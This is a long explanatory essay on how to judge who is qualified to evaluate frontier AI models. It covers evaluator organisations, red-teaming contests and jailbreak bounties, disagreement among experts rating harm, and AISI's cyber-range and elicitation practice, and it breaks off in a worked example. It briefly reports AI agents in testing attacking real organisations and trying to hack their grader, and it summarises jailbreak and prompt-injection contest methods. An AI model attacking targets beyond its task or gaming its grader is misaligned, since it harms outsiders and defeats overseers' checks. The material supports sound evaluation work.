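# What counts as expertise for evaluating frontier AI models

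## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and what could show that they are qualified

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. AI companies, governments and outside organisations test these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon, and for unsafe behaviour, such as lying or working around restrictions. An evaluator is a person or organisation that judges a model's risk by doing this testing or by examining the developer's own safety evidence. A third-party evaluator is one outside the company that built the model.

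There is no licence or common examination for evaluators of frontier AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet. Several laws nevertheless require expert or qualified evaluators, so somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of expertise.

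### The evaluators

AI companies test their own models first. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are the large developers, describes two stages of work by internal teams. A capability assessment tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, a mitigation assessment checks whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Company leaders use the findings to decide whether to release the model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 broadcast, the public gets a summary in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, but the card may give little detail on how the testers reached their results.

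The best-known outside evaluators are small research organisations, many of them non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the risks of models acting on their own and has investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. Apollo Research focuses on loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. OpenAI describes its arrangement with such groups as open-ended, and says they get an early version of a model, apply their own methods and return a claim about a particular ability or risk. Developers use these findings before releasing a model, and policymakers and journalists read what the evaluators publish.

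Some commercial testers, such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, publish benchmark scores that help customers choose between models. Consultancies sell assurance work, and in September 2026 Accenture became the first firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Some technology companies test other companies' models. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades developers on safety, listed Microsoft's red team among the outside testers of an OpenAI model, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

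Government institutes work mainly for their own governments. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Since November 2023 it has built one of the largest evaluation teams in the world. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. Ten such institutes belong to an international network that has published three joint testing exercises.

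Auditors check whether what a developer says about its safety and security is true, which can mean reading incident reports and interviewing staff as well as running tests. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* argues for such audits, modeled on industries where independent auditors review confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. California will designate bodies to do this work, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs).

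Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years, developers chose when to give outside evaluators access. In the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing tests of their hacking ability attacked real organisations. In the case that drew most attention, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry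 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Executives of six companies then signed a White House document pledging to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Meanwhile, California set up a scheme to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and Illinois ordered yearly audits by qualified professionals from 2028. Few of these texts could rely on an agreed definition of "qualified". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* rated developers' written safety policies and gave one developer 25 per cent for its outside review of test methods, partly because its policy named no reviewing organisations and set no sufficient criteria for their expertise.

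### Five kinds of evidence

Degrees are the easiest evidence to collect. A doctorate in virology shows that experts once tested the holder's knowledge of the field, and an evaluation team needs someone who can tell a correct answer about a pathogen from a fluent wrong one. But the doctorate doesn't show that its holder knows anything about AI models. *The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* uses a formal model of the supply of evaluators to argue that highly credentialed professionals who don't know what AI systems can do will write poor test questions at the frontier. On this account, ten thousand such people can't replace a hundred who have both kinds of knowledge, because most of their questions will be easy or moderately difficult, and every strong model does well on those. Even people with a degree in the right subject may not apply what they know. In an experiment from around 1970, Amos Tversky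 and Daniel Kahneman asked sophisticated methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases a study should have. The methodologists followed their intuition, broke rules they certainly knew, and got it wrong. An evaluator deciding how many times to run a test faces much the same question.

Years of experience show that someone has seen many cases and that employers kept them on, but not that they improved. The experience may also be in slightly different work from the job at hand. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, since it can't audit a role it lacks. If so, a decade as a security engineer would be weak evidence that someone can audit how a company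 trains its models. Experience can also become outdated because methods do. Many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot answering a user, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), whereas current models work for long stretches as agents with tools.

Publishing a method lets outsiders look for flaws, repeat the test and check whether the conclusion follows. Inviting that scrutiny is a risk that a weak evaluator would rather avoid. However, readers may mistake a method's popularity for validity. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a method's credibility should rest on empirical evidence of what it can measure and under which conditions, not on its origin or how many people use it. They point to forensic science, where reviewers have re-examined long-accepted techniques to see what evidence supported them. Even a sound method doesn't show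 that its author can carry it out under a deadline.

The most direct evidence that evaluators are qualified is how well they do on tasks with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like the ones forensic laboratories take, with some test cases hidden in routine work. Hiding them matters because people may take more care when they know they are being examined. Scores are most clearly useful when evaluators' confidence doesn't match their accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling sure. Still, a good score can mislead. A few successes may be luck, and known answers are available mostly for problems that somebody has already solved, which may be the less interesting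 ones for a frontier model.

Peer nomination, which means asking practitioners whom they would trust, can identify skill that no certificate records. Researchers who study fire crews treat a captain as an expert when colleagues say that a fire would have spread less if that captain had been there. But nomination works only if the peers have seen outcomes and don't all think alike. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies under evaluation, and they warn of an ideological "monoculture" in which both sides share social networks and a view of the risks. Nominations within such a group may show little more than who belongs to it.

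### When experience turns into skill

Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether to trust experienced professionals. Gary Klein had watched fire commanders make excellent decisions without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had run many experiments in which expert intuition failed. The two spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions.

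1. The environment is regular enough to learn. There must be stable relationships between cues a person could notice and what happens next, even if the person can't name the cues.
2. The person has had a real chance to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public clue to a share's future price is already reflected in the price. An environment can be regular even if it involves chance. Poker players can learn from experience because good bets pay off over time. The worst environments teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good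 at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

James Shanteau, another psychologist, had earlier sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, court judges, intelligence analysts and personnel selectors did badly, and the poor record of personnel selectors is a reason to worry about hiring evaluators by interview. Auditors appeared on both lists, perhaps because they are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is typical, which is a reason to qualify evaluators for particular tasks and to distrust general titles.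 They also found that a person's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is right.

Their analysis covers intuitive judgement, but much of evaluation doesn't depend on intuition. An evaluator can run code to see whether it crashes, and a colleague can recompute a statistic. The conditions matter for judgement calls, such as where to probe next, whether an odd transcript is alarming, and whether a safeguard would withstand a determined attacker. Where cues are weak, a fixed scoring rule will often do better than an experienced evaluator. In a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians with mechanical prediction, mostly in psychology and medicine, the mechanical method did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the rest.

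Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model fail or cause harm, builds expertise in finding failures well, because the attacker learns within minutes whether an attack worked. It is much less useful for learning to judge how serious those failures would be in the world. Forecasting builds expertise on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but not on distant ones, where the educated and experienced experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Review of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, is probably the worst of the three for building expertise. A reviewer may wait years to learn that an approval was a mistake, and *The Competence Shadow (2026)* points out about safety engineering generally that a table of possible failures that came from careful thought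 can look identical to one that an AI system drafted and a person approved with little scrutiny.

### Competence, independence and access

If an outside body reports nothing alarming about a new model, the report could be worthless because the evaluators lacked skill, had reason to please the developer, or saw too little. Each of these problems has its own remedy, though public debate tends to treat them as one. Competence is the ability to run the right test and read the result correctly. Independence is freedom from financial or other ties that could bias the findings. Access covers what the evaluator may use: the model with or without its safety filters, its internal workings, company documents, staff, and enough time. The open letter of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, lists expertise,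 independence and access as separate requirements.

Skilled evaluators often lack access. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra, reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, 20 business days or more are often necessary. A short report from those four days would provide almost no evidence of SecureBio's ability. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, which has one of the largest teams in the world but had no say in the decision (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to grow and warns that, without deeper access, outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

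Taking part in a test also doesn't show that a team could run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the international network's joint exercises. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. It is unknown whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the evaluation alone. Its contribution is evidence of skill in designing tasks, but provides little evidence either way about its skill in elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show its full ability.

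The three properties can also conflict. Employee-like access lets evaluators see more, but it also gives them more reasons to be lenient. Chiodo imagines auditors with a badge, a desk and a place at Friday drinks, who then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. He also thinks that documents alone are useless and that auditors mainly need access to people, so the contact they need can also weaken their independence. Competence can conflict with independence too. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A rule barring everyone with such a past would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

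## Red-teaming: finding failures and judging how serious they are

Red-teaming is probably the easiest evaluation work for an outsider to get into. Some contests accept people with any level of experience, pay cash prizes and judge entrants only by what they break. But the steps of a red-team exercise require different skills, and a contest tests only some of those skills.

### The steps of an exercise

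Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an exercise that shows most of the steps in red-teaming. The company built filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers, then invited outsiders to try to get past them.

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what access they would have and what they would be after. Anthropic was worried about people using a chat window to extract knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it wrote ten forbidden questions. Writing such questions takes domain expertise to distinguish information that would help a weapon-maker from information in any textbook. It also takes a realistic idea of the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its success rates as an upper bound because contestants could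 see more of an AI agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would.

People then probe the model for failures. In Anthropic's exercise, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours doing this over two months. Patience, inventiveness and a feel for how models respond all help, but an attacker who already has the list of questions doesn't need to know any chemistry. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Organisers asked for expertise ranging from none, through crowd workers, to licensed professionals and security practitioners, and allowed between thirty minutes and two weeks.

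Red-teaming includes confirming that a suspected failure is real, because models respond differently from one try to the next and an attack may work once and never again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, many no longer worked. At least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to beat. Confirming a failure takes ordinary experimental discipline, which means repeating the attempt, keeping the settings fixed and recording everything. The attacker's own opinion is a poor substitute. Contestants could look at a model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and some presumably submitted long shots, but only 8,648 of their 67,634 submissions passed, about one in eight.

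Judging severity means working out what someone could do with the output. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found this hard, and one remarked that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem" (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards). They were unsure whether a response was harmful as soon as the model complied with a bad request, or only if the information was accurate and usable. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had the same difficulty when one of them labelled 1,040 responses by hand. An annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. So the knowledge needed to judge severity changes with the topic, while the knowledge needed for probing mostly doesn't.

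Finally, red-teamers report what they found, in enough detail for the developer to reproduce and fix it. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without the instructions the red-teamers worked from. Red-teamers also need to know whom to tell. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop covered by the blog Freedom to Tinker that penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, had rules about whom to tell and when. When he found a flaw in AI, he wrote a paper and posted it online. A flaw in a model that other companies build on affects all of them, and it wasn't clear which of them he should warn.

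### How developers recruit outsiders

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which it describes as a detailed stress test of safeguards, from "subject-matter expert probing." For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts tested their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. They didn't need skill at jailbreaking because this version had no safeguards to get through.

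OpenAI runs bounties for attacks on its safeguards. In July 2025, its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten chemical and biological safety questions. The company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also considered new applicants. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that arrangement but used five questions. In July 2026, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The short application asks for a name, an affiliation and experience.

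Anthropic recruits attackers in much the same way. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025) encouraged applications from experienced red-teamers or people with "demonstrated expertise" in finding jailbreaks, so a record of finding them was enough. Under the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic judges how serious each jailbreak is and sets the payment using an internal rubric that scores how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

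*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that invited red-teamers from around the world and offered $171,800 in prizes. The contest's sponsors included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Microsoft has a permanent red team, whose director, Victoria Westerhoff, told the 2024 workshop that it works with colleagues across the company and with outside experts on specific types of harm. By her account, Microsoft seeks outsiders for their knowledge of a harm. OpenAI does the same with its panel, whereas bounties and contests are used to find people who can attack AI systems.

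Confidentiality terms make it hard for red-teamers to build a public track record. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. The agreement for its bounties covers every prompt, response and finding. People in Anthropic's programme may say that they take part, but they need permission to describe the jailbreaks they found, even ones Anthropic has already fixed. Secrecy is sensible when the subject is biological weapons, but it may hide a red-teamer's best work from the next employer, or from a regulator who wants to know whether that person is qualified. Public contests avoid this problem because organisers can name the winners.

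### Who succeeds

Public contests and bounties are the best evidence available on who is good at probing. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the results of another contest, held over ten days in September 2025 by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, and Hack The Box, which runs hacking challenges.

| Exercise | People | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
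| Anthropic, two-month bounty | 183 active | over 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | 339 | about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | 4 passed all eight questions, 1 with a universal jailbreak |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | over 62,000 successes |
| Bozdemir and colleagues, September 2025 | 504 registered, 217 active | 11 challenges in ten days | about 98% of active players solved the introductory task, 34% the last |
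| Dziemian and colleagues, published 2026 | 464 | about 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 8,648 successes |

In both of the large contests on AI agents, about 3 in 100 attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread unevenly among participants. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. They also found five families of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of these families each came entirely from one person. The largest family, with 63 attacks, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. In Anthropic's demo, just over 1 per cent of participants passed all eight questions, and a team of two produced the winning universal jailbreak.

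How much a success reveals about a red-teamer depends on the difficulty of the task. Nearly everyone who took part in the September 2025 contest solved the introductory task, so solving it is almost no evidence of skill. Failure against a very hard target is also weak evidence, because most people who attack one, including good red-teamers, will find nothing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts against an improved safeguard found one high-risk vulnerability. A single win can also be luck when contestants make hundreds of thousands of attempts between them. Repeated success against several models is better evidence of skill, and the person behind those 63 attacks had it.

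Whether credentials predict any of this is still unknown. The headline results break down successes by model and scenario, but don't give separate success rates for people with and without a computer science degree or a security job. The contestants also chose to enter, so they don't represent specialists or amateurs in general. A proper test would have specialists and amateurs attack the same model for the same number of hours. Feffer and colleagues list participant expertise as one of thirteen ways in which exercises differ, but they held it fixed in their own experiment.

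Even so, results are better evidence than credentials of someone's skill at probing models. A winner has succeeded against a target that hundreds of others failed to beat. But a win is not evidence of judgement about harm, because contest organisers make those judgements for the contestants. Gray Swan, the company that ran Dziemian and colleagues' contest, wrote the scenarios with developers and the British institute, and each scenario specified a harmful action and criteria for success. In the 2025 contest, AI systems gave the first verdict, and experts from the British and American government institutes were available to rule on appeals. Anthropic's demo graded each response by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards.

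Contestants got a target and quick feedback on whether they had hit it. Anthropic points out that its grader gave faster feedback than would be available to a real weapon-maker, who would have to try out the instructions. Contestants also didn't have to judge whether the target mattered. Someone could win every one of these contests without being able to tell a working laboratory protocol from a useless one, or to judge whether a chatbot's reply would harm a suicidal teenager.

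### How far experts agree on severity

If contest winners can't be assumed to judge severity well, the obvious alternative is to ask experts in the harm. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this approach in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented users who described problems such as psychosis, self-harm and addiction. They used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of each score, after practising together on examples for 90 minutes.

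The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or noise. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The correlation was 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for likelihood of harm, and no scale reached 0.30. Averaging the scores of all three psychiatrists raised the figure for severity to 0.41. By the standard formula, averaging about seven such experts would raise it to 0.60, which counts as good.

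The psychiatrists differed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over those about ADHD. Even on the most contested topics, the average deviation was only about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale. Deviations this small can occur alongside a very low correlation, because when most responses deserve similar scores, small differences between raters outweigh the differences between responses. The study is therefore good evidence that these three could not reliably rank fairly similar responses by danger, but weaker evidence that they would disagree about a plainly lethal one. Three American-trained raters are also a small sample, and each rated every response only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would be over time.

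Interviews afterwards explained some of the disagreement. One psychiatrist asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried about safe but cold replies that would make a person close the chat. The third put most weight on cultural context, and gave a high mark for "boundaries" only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. That psychiatrist scored 92 per cent of responses at 2 on this scale. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more discussion wouldn't help, because agreement would require somebody to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. This seems too pessimistic about the boundaries scale. A developer or regulator could decide whether a reminder is required, and raters would then mostly agree. But that rule would be a policy decision, and the raters' agreement would not show that it was right.

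Agreement was much higher in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which reports harm ratings by people who had written attack prompts, excluding ratings of their own prompts. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.80 overall and ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on the model. The psychiatrists' alpha for severity was about zero. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. One plausible reason is that some harms are visible in the text, while a reply to a depressed person has effects over months that a rater can't see. Psychiatrists also rarely learn how a particular sentence affected a patient, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for trustworthy intuition.

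Low agreement makes it hard to test whether evaluators are qualified. Kalkar and colleagues want proficiency tests with known answers, but nobody has an answer key for this kind of severity judgement. Scoring a candidate against one senior expert would mostly test whether the two share a philosophy. A panel's average isn't much better, since it may match no member's view. Examiners can test narrower skills: spotting factual errors, applying a written rule consistently, and giving the same response the same score twice.

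A red-team report that gives one expert's severity rating should carry less weight than the precise number suggests. Jafari and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish their agreement figures, that raters state their clinical approach before they start, and that items experts disagree on get further human review. This further review costs little and makes use of disagreement that a single rating would hide.

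Experts who can explain why they disagree are still more useful than laypeople who react to a prompt's wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate technical content about nuclear reactors or hacking may not know enough to have a real opinion. It cites harm ratings that differed by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording.

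### What people add when models do the probing

Models now do much of the probing. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. The researchers then tested how much the human-written part of an automated exercise matters. They took five real sets of instructions, written for human red-teamers by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the British institute, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. An AI attacker turned each version into 100 prompts and tried them on five models, 22,500 attacks in all, while everything else stayed the same.

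Instructions that described the harm very broadly or very specifically led to more successful attacks than those in between, and short or long instructions did better than medium ones. Including examples of harm was associated with more successful attacks, and including an explicit definition of harm with fewer. The pattern held when the team used a frontier model as both attacker and target. Feffer and colleagues conclude that people still shape the outcome through the instructions they write, and that the harms an exercise covers are chosen by its designers rather than discovered.

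That conclusion should be narrowed somewhat. A language model did the rewriting in the experiment, so drafting instructions doesn't require a person. People still choose which harms to look for, and that choice is part of the threat model. An AI judge also counted the successes, so some of the differences may reflect what the judge accepted rather than how dangerous the outputs were.

Wan and colleagues show that red-teaming results can depend heavily on the judge. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the automated judge. Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses. The judges all agreed on 928, mostly that the attack had failed. The 112 they split on included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator counted as successful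 attacks, so the judges were least reliable on successful attacks, which matter most. One judge's scores made the older of two models look more vulnerable, though that gap could have been chance. Another's made the newer one look more vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference between them. Wan and colleagues recommend writing down the criterion, checking the judge against a small sample labelled by people, and reporting what those people know. Their own human labels are a weak standard because they came from one person.

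The remedy has to account for Feffer and colleagues' finding that defining harm was associated with fewer successful attacks. An organiser could give the judges the full definition and the attackers a looser brief, which is another reason to treat probing and judging as separate jobs.

Automated judging does well where someone can state the right answer in advance. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded the harm done by AI agents from logs of their actions, and a panel of AI judges matched the reference grades closely, with an alpha of 0.91. But the judges shared blind spots, including chains of actions that escalated. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't fix an error they all make, but a person reading a sample of the logs might notice it. Anthropic's demo grader was also mostly reliable. It declined to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and a rerun would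 have changed the outcome for 0.26 per cent. Anthropic's staff found this by going back through the records.

Human contestants still find failures in the newest models, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to keep holding contests because fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date. But their contest had no automated competitor, so it can't show that a machine would have missed what the contestants found. The case for human specialists may be strongest in fields where nobody has yet collected examples of harm. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts from different domains have to supply the first problems and principles, which developers can then use to train automated tools. Models can probably draft many of those problems by now, but someone who knows the field still has to judge which ones describe a real danger.

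## Testing capabilities and safeguards before and after release

A deployment evaluation tests a model, its safeguards and its setting, before release or while people are using it, to inform a decision about that use. It needs more kinds of skill than red-teaming. Contest organisers give red-teamers a target and tell them whether they hit it, but a deployment evaluator has to choose the target, build it, judge whether it was hit and explain what the results mean. A mistake in an early step can affect the final score without anyone noticing.

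### Choosing the risk and the claim

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) maps the ways harm could happen before it designs tests, so that it can explain how a measured ability, such as writing a certain kind of code, might lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. This takes domain expertise and some knowledge of real attackers, part of which is secret. People who lack it tend to test whatever is easy to test. They might run a general hacking benchmark and treat the average score as a measure of risk, but AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. The type of harm also determines whom the test should imitate. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like one, because prompts in a specialist's vocabulary test for a different danger. AISI suggests taking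 prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced people.

The evaluator has to decide what kind of claim the test should support. OpenAI separates claims about what a model can do at its best, how well safeguards resist a given attacker, and whether one model outperforms another. A fair comparison gives both models the same tools and budget, so it can understate what a model could do with different tools. An inexperienced evaluator is likely to report a comparison score as the limit of the model's ability.

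METR's "time horizon" measure is a good example of how to compare models. It estimates the longest task an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. METR uses the same tasks and scoring for every model. When it enlarged the set of tasks and moved to new software, it announced the change and retested models.

### Building the test

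Much early testing of hacking ability used capture-the-flag puzzles, where the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. These are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. But Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, and poorly represented defenders who watch the network. So AISI began building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Private tests also reduce contamination, where a model does well because it has already seen the answers or can look them up.

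AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The model starts on an attacker's computer without login details and succeeds if it recovers the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which gives control of the research systems. Building such a range takes people who know how real companies set up their networks, how attackers get through them, and how to keep dozens of virtual machines running for days. Few organisations have all of these people, and even AISI relied on outside experts.

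AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the simulated network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also disclosed that, through its own mistake, the network's router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

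The success count couldn't have revealed this, because a model that gets in through an unintended gap ends the run with the same password as one that completes every intended step. A network engineer could scan the range from the attacker's computer before the first run and compare what is reachable with what the designers meant to expose. But that scan might have missed a gap that opens only to forged connections. Following the model's route in the run's records is a surer check.

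Because of the error, the result no longer shows that the models could get into this network from outside. It still shows what they can do once they can reach its internal systems, which is how AISI describes it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds if the older model ran on the same misconfigured network. Mathur reports that the next version will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

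The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. When every earlier model has failed a test, evaluators can't tell from those failures whether the next one is close to passing. In 2024, AISI recommended breaking hard tasks into milestones and giving partial credit, so that evaluators can see progress before the first full success. Choosing good milestones takes someone who knows which stages of an attack are hard.

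Evaluators also have to do much of this work before they get the model. AISI writes, reviews and approves its methods and a draft of the report in advance. It compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of publishing an analysis plan before collecting data. An evaluator who starts designing tests when the model arrives may still be fixing them when the developer releases it.

### Getting a model to show its full ability

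A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. AISI therefore asks developers for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual trained refusals. It then works on elicitation by trying different prompts, changing settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on the subject, and improving the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions and lets it retry after mistakes. This is mainly machine-learning engineering, which a virologist or security consultant may never have done. People without this skill often give a model one plain prompt and report that it can't do the task.

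An evaluation's result can depend on the details of the harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work during a long task. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator who can only follow the developer's instructions probably won't find anything the developer missed.

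Evaluators also limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may read and write in each attempt. When AISI raised the limit on one cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest limit. On Zero Energy, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest run cost about $50, which implies a little over 20 million tokens at the same price per token. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would probably have recorded no successes in the 12 attempts, even though the model succeeded in all of them.

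Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If an evaluator spends a week adjusting prompts until the model solves a set of tasks, and then reports the score on those same tasks, the score partly reflects the adjusting. Machine learning researchers usually guard against this by adjusting prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. Specialists from other fields may not know this convention.

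Testing safeguards takes similar skill in carrying out attacks. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections, its red team found a universal jailbreak, then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak throughout long tasks and kept it working across turns. Someone typing prompts by hand might have seen a few bad answers and missed how far an organised attacker could take them. OpenAI warns that testers can also exaggerate the danger by giving the simulated attacker far more resources than any real one would have.

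### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model can break into small office networks. In this invented example, the evaluator builds 20 tasks, runs each 10 times with a limit of 10 million tokens, and records 54 successes in 200 runs, or 27 per cent.

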